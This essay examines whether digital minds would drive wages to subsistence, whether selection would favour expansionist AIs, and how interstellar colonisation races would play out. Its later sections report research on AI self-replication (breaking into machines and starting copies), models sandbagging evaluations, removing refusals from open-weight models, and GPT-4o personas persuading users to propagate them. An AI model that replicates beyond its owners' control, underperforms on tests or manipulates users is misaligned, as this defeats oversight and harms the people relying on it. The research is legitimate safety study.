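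Epoch AI's article on wages puts much more weight on scarce resources. In its account, rapid invention could keep human wages rising for a time. Invention then slows, as Hanson also expects, and limited land and energy hold production back. The article puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century, but these numbers are a personal judgement and don't come from the model.

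Digital minds fare worse than humans even on Restrepo's assumptions. The human lawyer owns a brain that does the work of 60,000 units of compute, and her wage is in effect the rent on it. A digital lawyer has to rent those units, so it earns $60,000 and pays all of it to the owner of the hardware. Human wages could therefore rise while every digital mind without property lived at subsistence.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is more optimistic about wages. It uses data from the United States and 11 other industrialised countries to argue that wages would rise if labour received a smaller share of output. It estimates that the falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. This is a good reason not to equate a falling labour share with falling wages. But the paper describes economies in which a new worker takes 20 years to raise,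 and it does not imply that wages would hold up if employers could copy workers.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about work that is hard to automate. In its model, such work at first becomes more valuable as everything else gets cheaper, so the economy produces more of it. But doing the work generates data that AI systems learn from, and eventually they can do the work themselves. In the long run, wages stagnate in just those economies where different kinds of work depend on each other most.

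### Who decides to make a copy?

All of these models assume that somebody makes another worker whenever doing so is profitable. Hanson mentions that investors might own the machines and keep what the machines earn, or that the machines might be free and repay the cost of their creation as a debt. The wage is the same in either case, but an owner and a free mind may have different reasons for making copies.

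A firm that owns a mind will stop copying it when another copy would earn less than it costs to run. If one firm owned every mind able to do the work, it would stop much sooner, because each new copy reduces what all the others earn. In the model with a = 0.6, such a firm would run about 17 minds instead of 60, and each would earn 1.67 times its running cost. The firm would keep all of the difference as profit.

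A mind that owns itself may want copies for their own sake, as people want children. Hanson replies that lines of copies with this wish go broke. That seems right if they live on wages, but it's wrong if they own X, because they can spend their 40 units on new copies every year without running out. The new copies also work, so output rises and pays for still more of them. The process ends when there are 215 minds and output is 215, all of it spent on running costs. In this case free copying does put everyone at subsistence, including the owners, but it requires that the people with resources want nothing except more minds.

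Customers may instead decide how many digital minds are made, by ordering them for their own use. Shiller's estimate of the number of digital minds rests mainly on this idea. He identifies them by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality. One of his two estimates guesses how many customers there could be for each possible use, such as virtual friends, therapists and office workers, and how fast they would adopt it. The other projects the world's supply of AI chips and assumes that digital minds get 0.01% of it in a moderate scenario and 0.1% in an optimistic one.

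Both methods give totals between millions and tens of billions over the coming decades. The abstract of Shiller's report puts the number in 2050 at hundreds of millions, while his summary mentions billions, but both figures are so uncertain that the discrepancy matters little. The count also depends on what counts as an individual. If one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred customers as their friend, Shiller counts a hundred minds. He expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, so if there were a billion of them, only about 36 million would be running at any moment.

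Shiller's central forecast is far from a Malthusian world, since most of the minds in it are companions and assistants. His average across all scenarios is quite different because a few unlikely ones contain enormous numbers of simulated people and digital replacements for office workers. The economic argument is about those replacements. Shiller also notes that specialised tools with no personality or goals might do most of the work, in which case wages could fall to the cost of running software without any large population of minds. His estimate is some evidence against a crowded digital world by 2050, but it is almost no evidence about later periods, and he doesn't try to model what AGI might do to the trend.

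### An equal income for every mind

If most income goes to the owners of scarce resources, the obvious remedy is to tax them and share out the money. Trammell notes that land is unusually easy to tax because landlords can't move it abroad and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. Suppose a government takes all 40 units and gives every mind an equal stipend.

At first this works well, since each of the 60 minds earns 1 and receives a stipend of 0.67. But a new copy would also have an income of 1.67 and cost only 1 to run, so anyone can afford to make one. As copies multiply, the wage and the stipend both shrink. Copying stops being affordable at 215 minds, when the wage is 0.6 and the stipend is 0.4. The outcome is the same as when the owners of X care only about making copies. Without anyone intending it, the government has turned the whole surplus into extra minds at subsistence.

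Suppose the law requires anyone who makes a copy to give it enough of X to yield 1 unit a year. Copying then divides the creator's own property and takes nothing from anyone else's. In the model, the rent on X can support at most 22 minds this way. Because so few minds compete for work, each also earns a wage of 1.5. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar, a bond large enough to meet the offspring's needs, and also mention reproductive permits, which a government could ration by quota.

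| Rule | Minds | Output | Wage | Resource income per mind | Total per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners keep the rent | 60 | 100 | 1.0 | 0 (owners have 40) | 1.0 |
| Equal stipend, free copying | 215 | 215 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Each copy must own enough to live on | 22 | 54 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Under the endowment rule, each mind's income is two and a half times subsistence, but total output is only a quarter of what it is under the stipend, and there are about a tenth as many minds. The rule could also fail if a copy gambled away or sold its endowment, or if the price of electricity rose until the endowment no longer covered running costs. And it protects nobody if minds can go and copy themselves somewhere it isn't enforced.

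Shulman and Bostrom worry most about what an equal stipend would do to humans. A stipend that has fallen to a digital mind's subsistence level won't keep a human alive. Paying according to benefit would be no better, because the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. They argue that limits on copying need not be unfair to digital minds, since humans would accept similar limits on themselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, any society with a welfare system would soon regulate the machines. The analogy is persuasive for copies made at public expense, but it does less to justify stopping a mind that can pay for its own copies.

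They also suggest giving humans 0.01% of all resources and the rest to digital minds that benefit greatly from resources. If output had grown a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times what humanity produces today. Both sides would get most of what they want. They say the hard part is keeping such a bargain when one side vastly outnumbers the other.

### Farmers, plagues and large families

The claim that populations grow until wages reach subsistence rests mostly on the history of farming. Epoch AI's article and *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk posted online, both give the usual account, in which land was the most important input, labour was plentiful, and one more worker produced just enough to live on.

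*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, by a historian of Rome, disputes this but accepts that population pressed on wages. In Europe, wages were under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it, as the small model would predict. With a = 0.6, a plague that killed a third of the workers would raise survivors' wages by about 18%. But the historian doesn't think the plague was a Malthusian limit, because trade routes, crowded cities and unfamiliar germs contributed more to it than hunger did. He also argues that better tools, mills, draught animals and trade could create headroom that lasted for centuries.

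There is decent historical evidence that more workers mean lower wages when land is scarce, but weaker evidence that farming societies spent most of their time at the population limit. The first claim matters more for digital minds, because the slow growth that kept farming populations below the limit wouldn't apply to them.

The same history is relevant to how the 40 units would be used. When a farming society produced more food than its farmers needed, it could feed people who did other work. The elite mostly decided what that work would be, and often chose war, monuments or luxuries for themselves. Roman elites also paid for aqueducts and public baths that the urban poor could use. How well ordinary people lived depended partly on landowners' tastes, and how well people or minds lived alongside the owners of X would likewise depend partly on those owners' tastes.

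Some human groups keep having large families even in rich countries, and they are the closest living parallel to minds that copy themselves for the sake of copying. A group that starts as one person in a thousand and doubles every 20 years would equal the rest of the population in about 200 years, if the rest stayed constant in number and the group's children stayed in it and kept its habits. Eric Kaufmann argued in 2010 that groups with high birth rates would come to outnumber everyone else in roughly this way.

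Trammell disagrees, at least for a world in which income comes from capital. Parents with ten children leave each of them a tenth of the family fortune, so large families become numerous and poor while wealth collects among people who save. He makes an exception for a world in which governments permanently cap the gap between the highest incomes and the median. Having many children would then no longer make each child much poorer, and the most fertile could come to dominate after all. This is the stipend problem on a human timescale. Digital minds would reach it sooner, and fewer of their descendants would stop multiplying, because an exact copy starts out with its original's desires, while a child can grow up to want a small family.

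## Would selection act on digital minds?

Exact copying helps selection because a copy keeps its original's desires, so whatever makes one line of minds grow faster passes intact to the next generation. But if every copy is perfect, the members of a line never differ, and selection cannot favor some of them over others. The feared outcome, in which minds bent on expansion crowd out the rest, therefore requires that such minds keep appearing or that some existed from the start.

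### Copying without errors

Cells catch most mistakes when they copy genes, but not all. Computers can do far better with only a few extra copies. Suppose a mind takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in storage. A single copy would pick up about 8 million errors. If the operator keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, an error survives only where at least two copies fail in the same place, which leaves about 24 errors. With five copies, at least three would have to fail in the same place, and fewer than one mind in 10,000 would contain any error.

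The operator can also compute a short numerical fingerprint of the file and refuse to run any copy whose fingerprint differs from the original's. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a random change has about a 1 in 10^77 chance of going undetected.

Bostrom adds encryption to these defences. Evolution can proceed by small steps because many natural mutations alter a creature slightly and leave it alive, but a random change to an encrypted design would almost certainly wreck it. He thinks engineers could use encryption to make self-replicating machines "evolution-proof", which also matters for probes that copy themselves across space.

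These methods protect a file from accidental changes, so random mutation could become negligible. But they don't stop anyone from editing a mind on purpose, and they can't keep its values fixed while it works, because a mind that learns is supposed to change.

### Where new kinds of mind would come from

Error correction does not affect Bostrom's other sources of variety, which are learning, swapped modules, and new ideas that spread between minds. Swapped modules are especially hard to police. If a mind has 20 modules and the market offers ten versions of each, there are 10^20 possible minds, far too many to test for a hidden preference for expansion.

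An operator could restart every mind from the same saved state each morning, but then no mind would get better at its job. Bostrom thinks that reliably preventing expanders from arising might require a completely static society, with no personal experiments, enhancement or reorganisation. He considers such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. It would presumably also lose ground to any rivals that let their minds learn.

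Values could also drift without any selection. Suppose that each week one in 1,000 of the minds that still enjoy leisure permanently loses the taste for it. Half of them will have lost it after 693 weeks, or about 13 years, even if the change brings no advantage. If minds regained the taste at the same rate, the share that enjoys leisure would settle at half. Bostrom argues that anyone who wants to preserve a set of values has to ensure that at least as many minds regain them as lose them, and nothing guarantees that this will happen.

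Bostrom thinks preventing new expanders from appearing would come too late, because he sees no practical and ethical way to remove those among the first uploads who are willing to copy themselves. His argument is convincing for uploads, who would come from a large and varied human population, but less so for AI systems, which come from a few companies.

One commentator argued in 2026 that this difference matters a great deal. The commentator concedes that if many equally intelligent minds were picked at random from all possible designs and made to compete for scarce resources, ruthless ones would probably win. But the commentator expects developers to explore only a very small part of the possible designs, because leading models cost so much to train that a handful of companies will dominate, and the next tier of models will probably borrow heavily from theirs. The first superintelligence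 would be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT, and its goals, if it had coherent ones, would come from its training. Stray models with worse goals would matter less because they would also be weaker.

This weakens forecasts that assume every conceivable mind will compete. But it offers less protection than it might seem, because copiers that start out rare can still catch up by doubling unless their share is exactly zero. The lone copier in a million that caught up with everyone else in 20 weeks would need only 40 if it started as one in a trillion.

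Zero would be hard to maintain because altering a mind costs far less than building one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that basic, cheap techniques can remove the refusals trained into models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. The commentator also accepts that people could create a Malthusian world by releasing self-spreading agents onto the internet, or by giving AIs capital and letting them take over the economy.

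### Which tastes would win

If new kinds of mind do appear, selection could affect which attitudes to saving, work and offspring spread. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) study a population whose size depends on how its members choose to live. Selection acts on their preferences, and the environment limits their numbers. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences with the highest biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

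A simplified example shows why these two results go together. Suppose digital minds share 100 units of sunlight equally. A mind with x units of sunlight and k units of tools produces √(kx) units of output a year. A tenth of its tools wear out each year, and the output left after replacing them must be enough to run the mind, which takes 1 unit a year. Three lines of minds differ only in the share of output they put into tools.

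| Share of output spent on tools | Tools per unit of sunlight | Output per unit of sunlight | Left after replacing tools | Minds that 100 units can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 250 |
| 80% | 64 | 8 | 1.6 | 160 |

The spendthrift line has too few tools, and the miserly line devotes so much to replacing its many tools that its members have no more to live on than the spendthrifts do. When all three lines compete, the middle one keeps growing until there are 250 minds with 0.4 units of sunlight each. After replacing their tools, its members then have exactly the 1 they need, while members of the other two lines have only 0.64, so those lines die out.

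Economists call the middle line's policy the *golden rule*, the rate of saving that gives the highest level of consumption a society can sustain across generations. Hansson and Stuart find that selected agents follow this rule, acting as if they gave every future generation's welfare the same weight as their own. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) says the main result should be obvious to readers, since selection favours people whose wishes lead them to maximise fitness.

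The winners' patience depends on how fast the population is growing. According to Collins, the model implies a discount rate (the rate at which people mark down future benefits) equal to long-run population growth. Hansson and Stuart used European population figures since 1500 to estimate this rate at between zero and a few per cent a year.

For digital minds the rate could vary much more widely. If a line of copies doubles every week, saving money makes no sense unless the savings double every week too, so selection would favour minds that copy themselves at once. Once the population levels off, there is no longer a reason to hurry, and selection in that crowded world would favour minds that save.

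Copying also removes a source of impatience that humans may have inherited. Hanson (1997) notes in a mailing-list post, *Evolved Preferences*, that sexual reproduction in a stable population should favour people who halve the value of a benefit for each generation they have to wait. The usual explanation is that a child carries only half of a parent's genes. This is a discount of about 2.8% a year if a generation lasts 25 years, which Hanson thinks fits historic interest rates. An exact copy inherits everything from the original, so there is no reason to discount its interests.

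He also reports a result by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors would win under asexual reproduction. The winners are as patient as possible, cautious about risks to their whole fortune, and more accurate in their beliefs than their rivals. Even a small error is costly over time. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two families repeatedly bet their whole fortunes, dividing them between heads and tails in proportion to what they believe. One family knows the true odds and the other thinks the coin is fair. The ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail, so it typically doubles about every 34 tosses.

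The traits that selection favors can depend on the environment. In Hansson and Stuart's model, harsh environments select for more work, more saving and more capital per person, and they suggest this might explain why regions with hard winters were the first to escape the Malthusian state. Collins finds the suggestion intuitive but hard to reconcile with the dense populations that some of those regions later had.

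The results also describe an equilibrium that real populations may not have reached. Collins notes that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule would require. The sunlight example also assumes that every line draws on a common supply. If each line owned its sunlight securely, the spendthrifts would have fewer members than the others but wouldn't disappear.

The words "as if" also matter, because the theory predicts how much the winners save, work and reproduce but explains little about why. A mind could follow the golden rule because it loves its descendants, because it enjoys thrift, or without feeling anything. Hanson's 1994 forecast of how upload values would evolve drew on Hansson and Stuart and has the same limit. Whether the winners would have friends or hobbies depends on how much time and resources those take, which the theory does not specify.

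### Breeding and going feral

In these models the environment does the selecting, whereas people do most of it with today's AI, which makes the process closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Developers decide which systems to train and which to retire, and customers decide which ones get the most use.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this would give humans little protection. He argued that the conditions for selection hold because AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the ones their makers started from, and some spread more widely than others. He expected companies and armed forces under competitive pressure to hand work to whichever AIs get results, even ones that deceive people or accumulate power, and more cautious competitors to lose ground. He also doubted that the mechanisms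 behind animal kindness would help, because humans aren't the AIs' relatives and AIs that can manage without humans gain little by doing them favours. He expected selfish AIs to spread unless people designed their motives carefully, constrained what they could do and built institutions that rewarded cooperation. At the time, AI agents could do very little on their own, so his argument was mostly a prediction.

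The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection need not produce selfishness when people control it. They accept that AI development may meet a minimal definition of natural selection. But evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and the more that intelligent agents steer it towards traits they want, the less reason there is to expect it to produce the drives found in wild animals. Breeders can select for docility, and even a ruthless market can reward obedience if customers want obedient products. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that competition among AIs could be very dangerous if they escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own.

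Their reply fills a gap in the argument, because competition between companies differs from competition between AIs. A company whose software disobeys its customers may well go out of business. But developers, like breeders, can only select for what they notice. Rice farmers have pulled up barnyard grass by hand for so many generations that some of it has come to look like rice. Similarly, a developer who rejects every model that misbehaves in tests might get models that behave well in general or only in tests. The AI Security Institute found that some models could deliberately underperform in its evaluations when told to, though by late 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted.

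Breeding could also keep humans safe but be bad for the minds themselves. Farmers have bred meat chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Hanson's lenders are breeders of this kind, since they look for uploads willing to work for very little. Human control therefore answers Hendrycks better than it answers Bostrom's worry about endless drudgery.

### Can models copy themselves?

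An AI can go feral only if it can reproduce without its owner's help. The AI Security Institute measures progress towards this with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the abilities this requires, such as obtaining computing power, starting a copy and keeping it running. On the 11 tests for which the Institute reports a trend, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were best at the early stages, getting money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. The tests are simplified versions of the real tasks, and the Institute cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to do so spontaneously.

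More recent tests cover more of the replication process. In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* described a laboratory test in which a model had to break into another computer and start a working copy there. One version of Qwen, a family of models with public weights, succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, and a smaller version succeeded in 33%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%.

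The last two figures need careful interpretation because Opus and GPT-5.4 were copying Qwen rather than themselves. The new copy received the parent's instructions and supporting software but ran on a different model, which would satisfy the inheritance condition only in part. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and Palisade Research found that successful copies could make more copies.

A chain of copies grows only if each member leaves more than one successor on average before somebody shuts it down. With a success rate of 33%, each copy would have to try more than three machines on average. Real networks would probably be harder to enter than a laboratory's, and copies would be easier to spot. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a monitored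 network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One said that replication by the most powerful models is not currently feasible because of the resources it would need.

Smaller models avoid part of that problem. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic published in October, in which models had to find vulnerable devices, copy themselves there and keep spreading. Models with under 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. When Anthropic removed some of the security steps, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. Anthropic warned that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. It expected them to spread slowly and depend on poorly secured hardware,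 but to be hard to shut down because there would be no central switch.

These tests cover only copying, which is one part of selection, and don't show one variety of copy outgrowing another. For that to happen, copies would have to differ in ways they pass on, which might be easier for agents made mostly of text than for models.

### Agents made of text

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model into a persistent assistant. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by researchers at Northeastern University, describes such an agent as having its own workspace, files and memory, and adapting continuously as it installs tools and fixes bugs. The agent's reasoning comes from the language model, which often runs on a company's servers, and its personality and aims come from a few text files.

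*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) points out that these files total only about 50 kilobytes. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, 20 million times as much. An agent of this kind could therefore reproduce without copying the model, by placing its files on another server and starting a new instance there. This is harmless when an owner asks for it, but the essay focuses on agents that spread after their owners have stopped paying attention or lost control.

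Such agents could meet all three conditions for selection. A copy inherits the original's files. The files vary because agents can rewrite them at any time, and these changes are often sensible, whereas genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Agents can also split and combine their files freely, so there would be no sharp boundaries between species. Agents that are better at finding money and servers, or more inclined to spread, would leave more copies. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that agents would therefore become more able and more inclined to spread, within limits set by the models they use.

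These limits are considerable. An agent that runs on a company's model depends on that company's willingness to serve it, and may behave quite differently if it has to switch to another model. It also has to compete with other buyers to pay for computing. An agent that earns less than it costs to run will stop running, which is literally the subsistence condition in the small model. Some agents have already tried to fund themselves, and according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, many of these attempts fail and some succeed.

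The essay doesn't consider the agents a likely threat to human survival. It compares them to computer viruses, which can be hard to eliminate. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malicious program Emotet, but within a year it was spreading again. Such viruses copy themselves easily but can't adapt on their own, whereas an agent could look for a way around each new obstacle.

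Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave an early look at how agents interact in large numbers. Tens of thousands took part, compared with tens or perhaps hundreds in earlier demonstrations. In the February 2026 newsletter issue *Import AI 443*, Clark called it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with real-world messiness. The agents posted about security flaws, cryptocurrency scams, and how it felt to change identity when their underlying model switched from Claude to a Chinese rival.

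A popular post did not make its author more numerous, so this was not evolution. At most, agents could pick up ideas from one another, as people do. It was also hard to know how many posts came from humans pretending to be agents or telling agents what to write, and by March the site had lost almost all its momentum. Clark raises the possibility that somebody could filter such a site for posts that solve real problems and train future models on them. That would be closer to selection, because the habits of successful agents would pass to the next generation, with whoever did the filtering acting as the breeder.

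Something closer to evolution had already happened in 2025, among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Certain "awakened" personas, which described themselves as beings in the process of becoming, persuaded people to paste prompts into new conversations that recreated the same persona. The prompt was the inherited material, which users copied from one conversation to the next. According to *persona self replication experiment* (2026), OpenAI ended the wave by training its models against these personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service despite users' protests. The prompts still exist, but pasting them into another model doesn't reliably produce the same character.

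This episode supports Boudry and Friederich, since the developer, acting as breeder, got its way. It also shows a weakness in relying on breeders, because customers had grown attached to a trait the developer wanted to remove. The developer could overrule them because it controlled the weights and the hardware, it was willing to act, and no rival offered to host the personas.

The experiment tested whether such a persona could move to a new model if it had better help. With a stronger model's assistance, the persona specified what a copy should preserve, and the researchers trained an ordinary GPT-4o to that specification. The original then had to say which of two answers was its own and which was the copy's. It was right in 58% of 50 trials, which is not reliably better than guessing. Against a copy built on a very different model, it was right in 52%.

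This result may not show faithful inheritance, because both copies were also given the persona's written instructions. Without the instructions, the original told itself apart from the GPT-4o copy 98% of the time. When an untrained GPT-4o was given the instructions, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 78% of trials. The original's judgement is therefore a poor measure of how good a copy is. In a separate test, training changed the new model's stated preferences towards the persona's identity, even without the instructions. Training therefore passed something on to the copy, though most of the recognisable character seems to have come from the text.

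No published case yet shows AIs reproducing on their own over many generations, with inherited differences that make some lines outgrow others. The personas of 2025 came closest, but they needed human help for every copy, and nobody seems to have measured whether some variants spread faster because of their differences. The lines that have lasted belong to companies. A new Claude or GPT model inherits much of its predecessor's data, methods and character, and the models that customers prefer get more hardware. This arguably meets the minimal definition of selection, but a company still decides whether to make a next generation and what it should be like.

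## Would a race for space consume what it captures?

A company can retire an AI system it dislikes because it controls the hardware, but nobody could do that to a colony of digital minds a thousand light years away, since the order would take a thousand years to arrive. Nearly all the resources that minds could ever use are at least that far from Earth. Hanson calls these resources the *cosmic commons* because nobody owns them and they go to whoever arrives first.

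Bostrom's expanders end up with nearly everything, but the resources they capture survive. In 1998, Hanson raised the bleaker possibility that the race might consume the resources the racers capture.

### Life at the leading edge

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of colonists spreading outwards from one star:

1. A probe lands at an unoccupied star system.
2. It turns local matter into mines, factories and power stations, which build more of the same.
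3. The colony spends what it has built on launching new probes.
4. Dust, radiation and breakdowns destroy most of them. The survivors land at systems further out and start again.

Let x be the distance a probe flies, v its speed, and T the time from one landing to the next. The flight takes x/v years, which leaves the colony T − x/v years to grow. R(T − x/v) is what the colony has built by then, after paying for its launch site. C is the cost of one probe, and A is the number that must set out for one to arrive on average. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds is then

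G = R(T − x/v) / (C·A)

The wave moves x light years every T years, so its average speed is x/T. At the very front, every system ahead is empty, and the only colonists who stay there are those who travel as fast as possible without dying out. They maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

Suppose probes fly 50 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 100 years. A colony starts with 1 unit of resources and doubles them every 10 years, so it has about 1,000 units after a century. Each probe takes 10 units to build, and one in 100 survives.

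| Years of growth before launch | Resources | Probes launched | Average survivors | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.263 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 110 | 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 0.238 |

Colonists who launch after 90 years advance fastest, but their numbers halve every generation and they soon vanish. Those who wait 110 years double their numbers every generation, but after 100,000 years they are about 1,200 light years behind the group that launches between these two times, which is the only one to stay at the front. In the full model, colonists also choose how far and how fast to fly, but the same reasoning applies. If two probes per colony survived on average, colonists could launch a little sooner without dying out, and those who did would pull ahead.

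At the leading edge, a colony multiplies its resources a thousandfold, then uses all of them to get an average of one probe to the next star.

Colonists would also put a lot of resources into tougher probes. If one plain probe in a trillion survives the trip and every light year is equally dangerous, shielding that halves the danger per light year raises the chance of survival to its square root, one in a million. A colony should then be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each shielded probe as on a plain one.

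### What the fire would leave behind

Hanson's assumptions about technology are fairly weak, but he assumes a lot about the colonists. Their values must differ or change along the way, and each colony must be free to act on its own values. The wave of colonization must also pass through enough generations for the fastest strategies to take over the front. Hanson further assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty systems, and that technology has stopped improving, so colonists who fall behind can't catch up by inventing something better.

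*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's later book chapter about life in a million years, adds the crucial assumption that no probe can travel a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage. He gives at least a 5% chance that the full set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

Hanson's 1998 paper compares the wave of colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because colonists in a hurry use only what they can quickly turn into probes. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years, so a colony that caught all its light for a century would use a hundred-millionth of the total. Hanson suggests that an alien wave might have passed this way without leaving obvious marks. When he wrote, a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that matter around each one blocked less than 1% of its light.

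Neither work estimates what share of resources the race would burn, and the model is compatible with a very small share. Much of the loss would instead come from colonists leaving the remaining resources unused. Those who fall behind still want to be at the front, as their ancestors did, so they grow only where growth is fast and then leave.

The later chapter weakens this conclusion too. Sometimes a launch will not quite exhaust a colony's resources, and those who stay behind can settle there permanently. Hanson thinks selection would only weakly disfavor colonies that leave such settlers. In the example above, a colony that left them a millionth of its resources could make up the difference by launching about eight minutes later. Over 2,000 hops across the Milky Way, such delays would add up to about ten days.

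A few settlers could turn an empty region into a crowded one by sending probes to the abandoned systems nearby. Hanson expects the first settlers at a system to be able to hold it, so what the region was like would depend for a long time on which colonists had left some members behind, choices he calls "somewhat arbitrary". The frontier might be as harsh as he says while most of the colonised universe was very different.

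### Race first and flourish later

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, went further in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians would fall behind if they stopped to build cities along the way, but they can wait. Their probes can behave almost exactly like Locust probes until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then begin creating those lives.

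The two kinds of probe would differ mainly in their stored instructions. Both need software to run them, maps of the sky and a vast technical library. Shulman suggests that instructions for what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to this data, and that the data would be a small part of the probe. He estimates that the addition might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, or less than four days' flight at close to light speed. Chance differences in their routes would matter far more.

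The trillionth is a guess, but Shulman's argument would hold even if the penalty were much larger. If it were one part in a million, the Eudaimonians would be only 10,000 light years behind, a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

If there were no limit to how far civilisations could travel, any speed penalty would eventually let the faster wave begin to enclose the slower one. If the two started 10 light years apart, a penalty of a trillionth would cancel out that distance after 10 trillion light years. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the limit for anything leaving now, even at the speed of light, at about 15 billion light years, which is roughly 1/650 of the distance at which the penalty would start to matter.

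Shulman also expects the burning to decline as the universe fills up. A colony that dismantles a star to help distant probes gains nothing if those probes have nowhere left to go. The Eudaimonians would therefore have no reason to burn the last systems they took.

Hanson largely agreed in the discussion that followed. He wrote that colonists who controlled much of the early frontier could control much of the final territory if they competed as hard as everyone else and used their systems for other things only after falling too far behind. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. This seems right for simple instructions, which should be easy to copy without errors, but less clearly right for the learning minds that might have to interpret them after a billion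 years.

Another commenter doubted that colonists could defend what they had captured with few resources, or that anyone would fund a distant paradise that gave them nothing in return. He also worried that running out of power might feel to the probes like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for minds, so even miserable ones would matter little compared with what came later. He also thought a paradise would attract support more easily than a swarm of Locusts. The commenter became somewhat less pessimistic, though the question about defence remained open.

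### Stealing a rival's strategy

Shulman's argument has a more general form, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls *strategy-stealing*. Suppose an AI with bad goals has a plan for gaining influence over the distant future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the assumption that a group of humans with similar resources could follow an analogous plan and gain about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. Under this assumption, if people with good values held 99% of resources and the AI held 1%, they could divide into 99 groups, each copying the AI's plan, and expect to have about 99% of the influence.

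Christiano made an evolutionary version of the argument in 2013. He argued that selection need not favour selfishness, despite the common assumption that it does, because anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whether they plan to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. Like Blume and Easley, he expected the most patient to win, so that those with the most influence in a thousand years would be those who care now about what happens then.

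Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that this could keep altruism from disappearing but doubts that altruists would win. Companies, armies and rich egoists can plan strategically too, and someone who expects to live for a billion years has a selfish reason to care about events a million years from now. Tomasik also expects selection to remove much of the kindness that people now feel by accident of evolution, so that the remaining altruists would mainly be those who think strategically about the far future. He guesses that altruists will have about the same share of power as they have among today's elites, which would make them a minority.

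I think Tomasik is right about this. Copying a rival's strategy can stop a group's share from shrinking, but it can't help the group gain on an equally patient rival. On this view, the values that people and digital minds have when the race begins matter most.

Even that requires good agents to do the copying. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI which defers to its owners may inherit their mistakes. Christiano shares some of this worry. He thinks people might hand their resources to an AI whose goals only seemed good at the time, or might not care about the distant future. For example, a founder who wants happy cities around the nearest star this century won't win a race that lasts billions of years.

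Copying can also fail when one side cares more than the other about avoiding destruction. In an example from an online discussion, two groups compete for a prize. The cautious group values winning at 3, its rival winning at 2, and the prize being destroyed at 0. The reckless group values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. Each group in turn may start a fight, which it has a 60% chance of winning. If it doesn't win, the prize is destroyed. If neither group fights, each has an even chance of winning.

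The cautious group moves first. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it. If it waits, the reckless group will fight, because a 60% chance is better than an even one, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Surrender is worth 2, so the cautious group surrenders, even though it has the same weapons and moves first.

### Long hops and few generations

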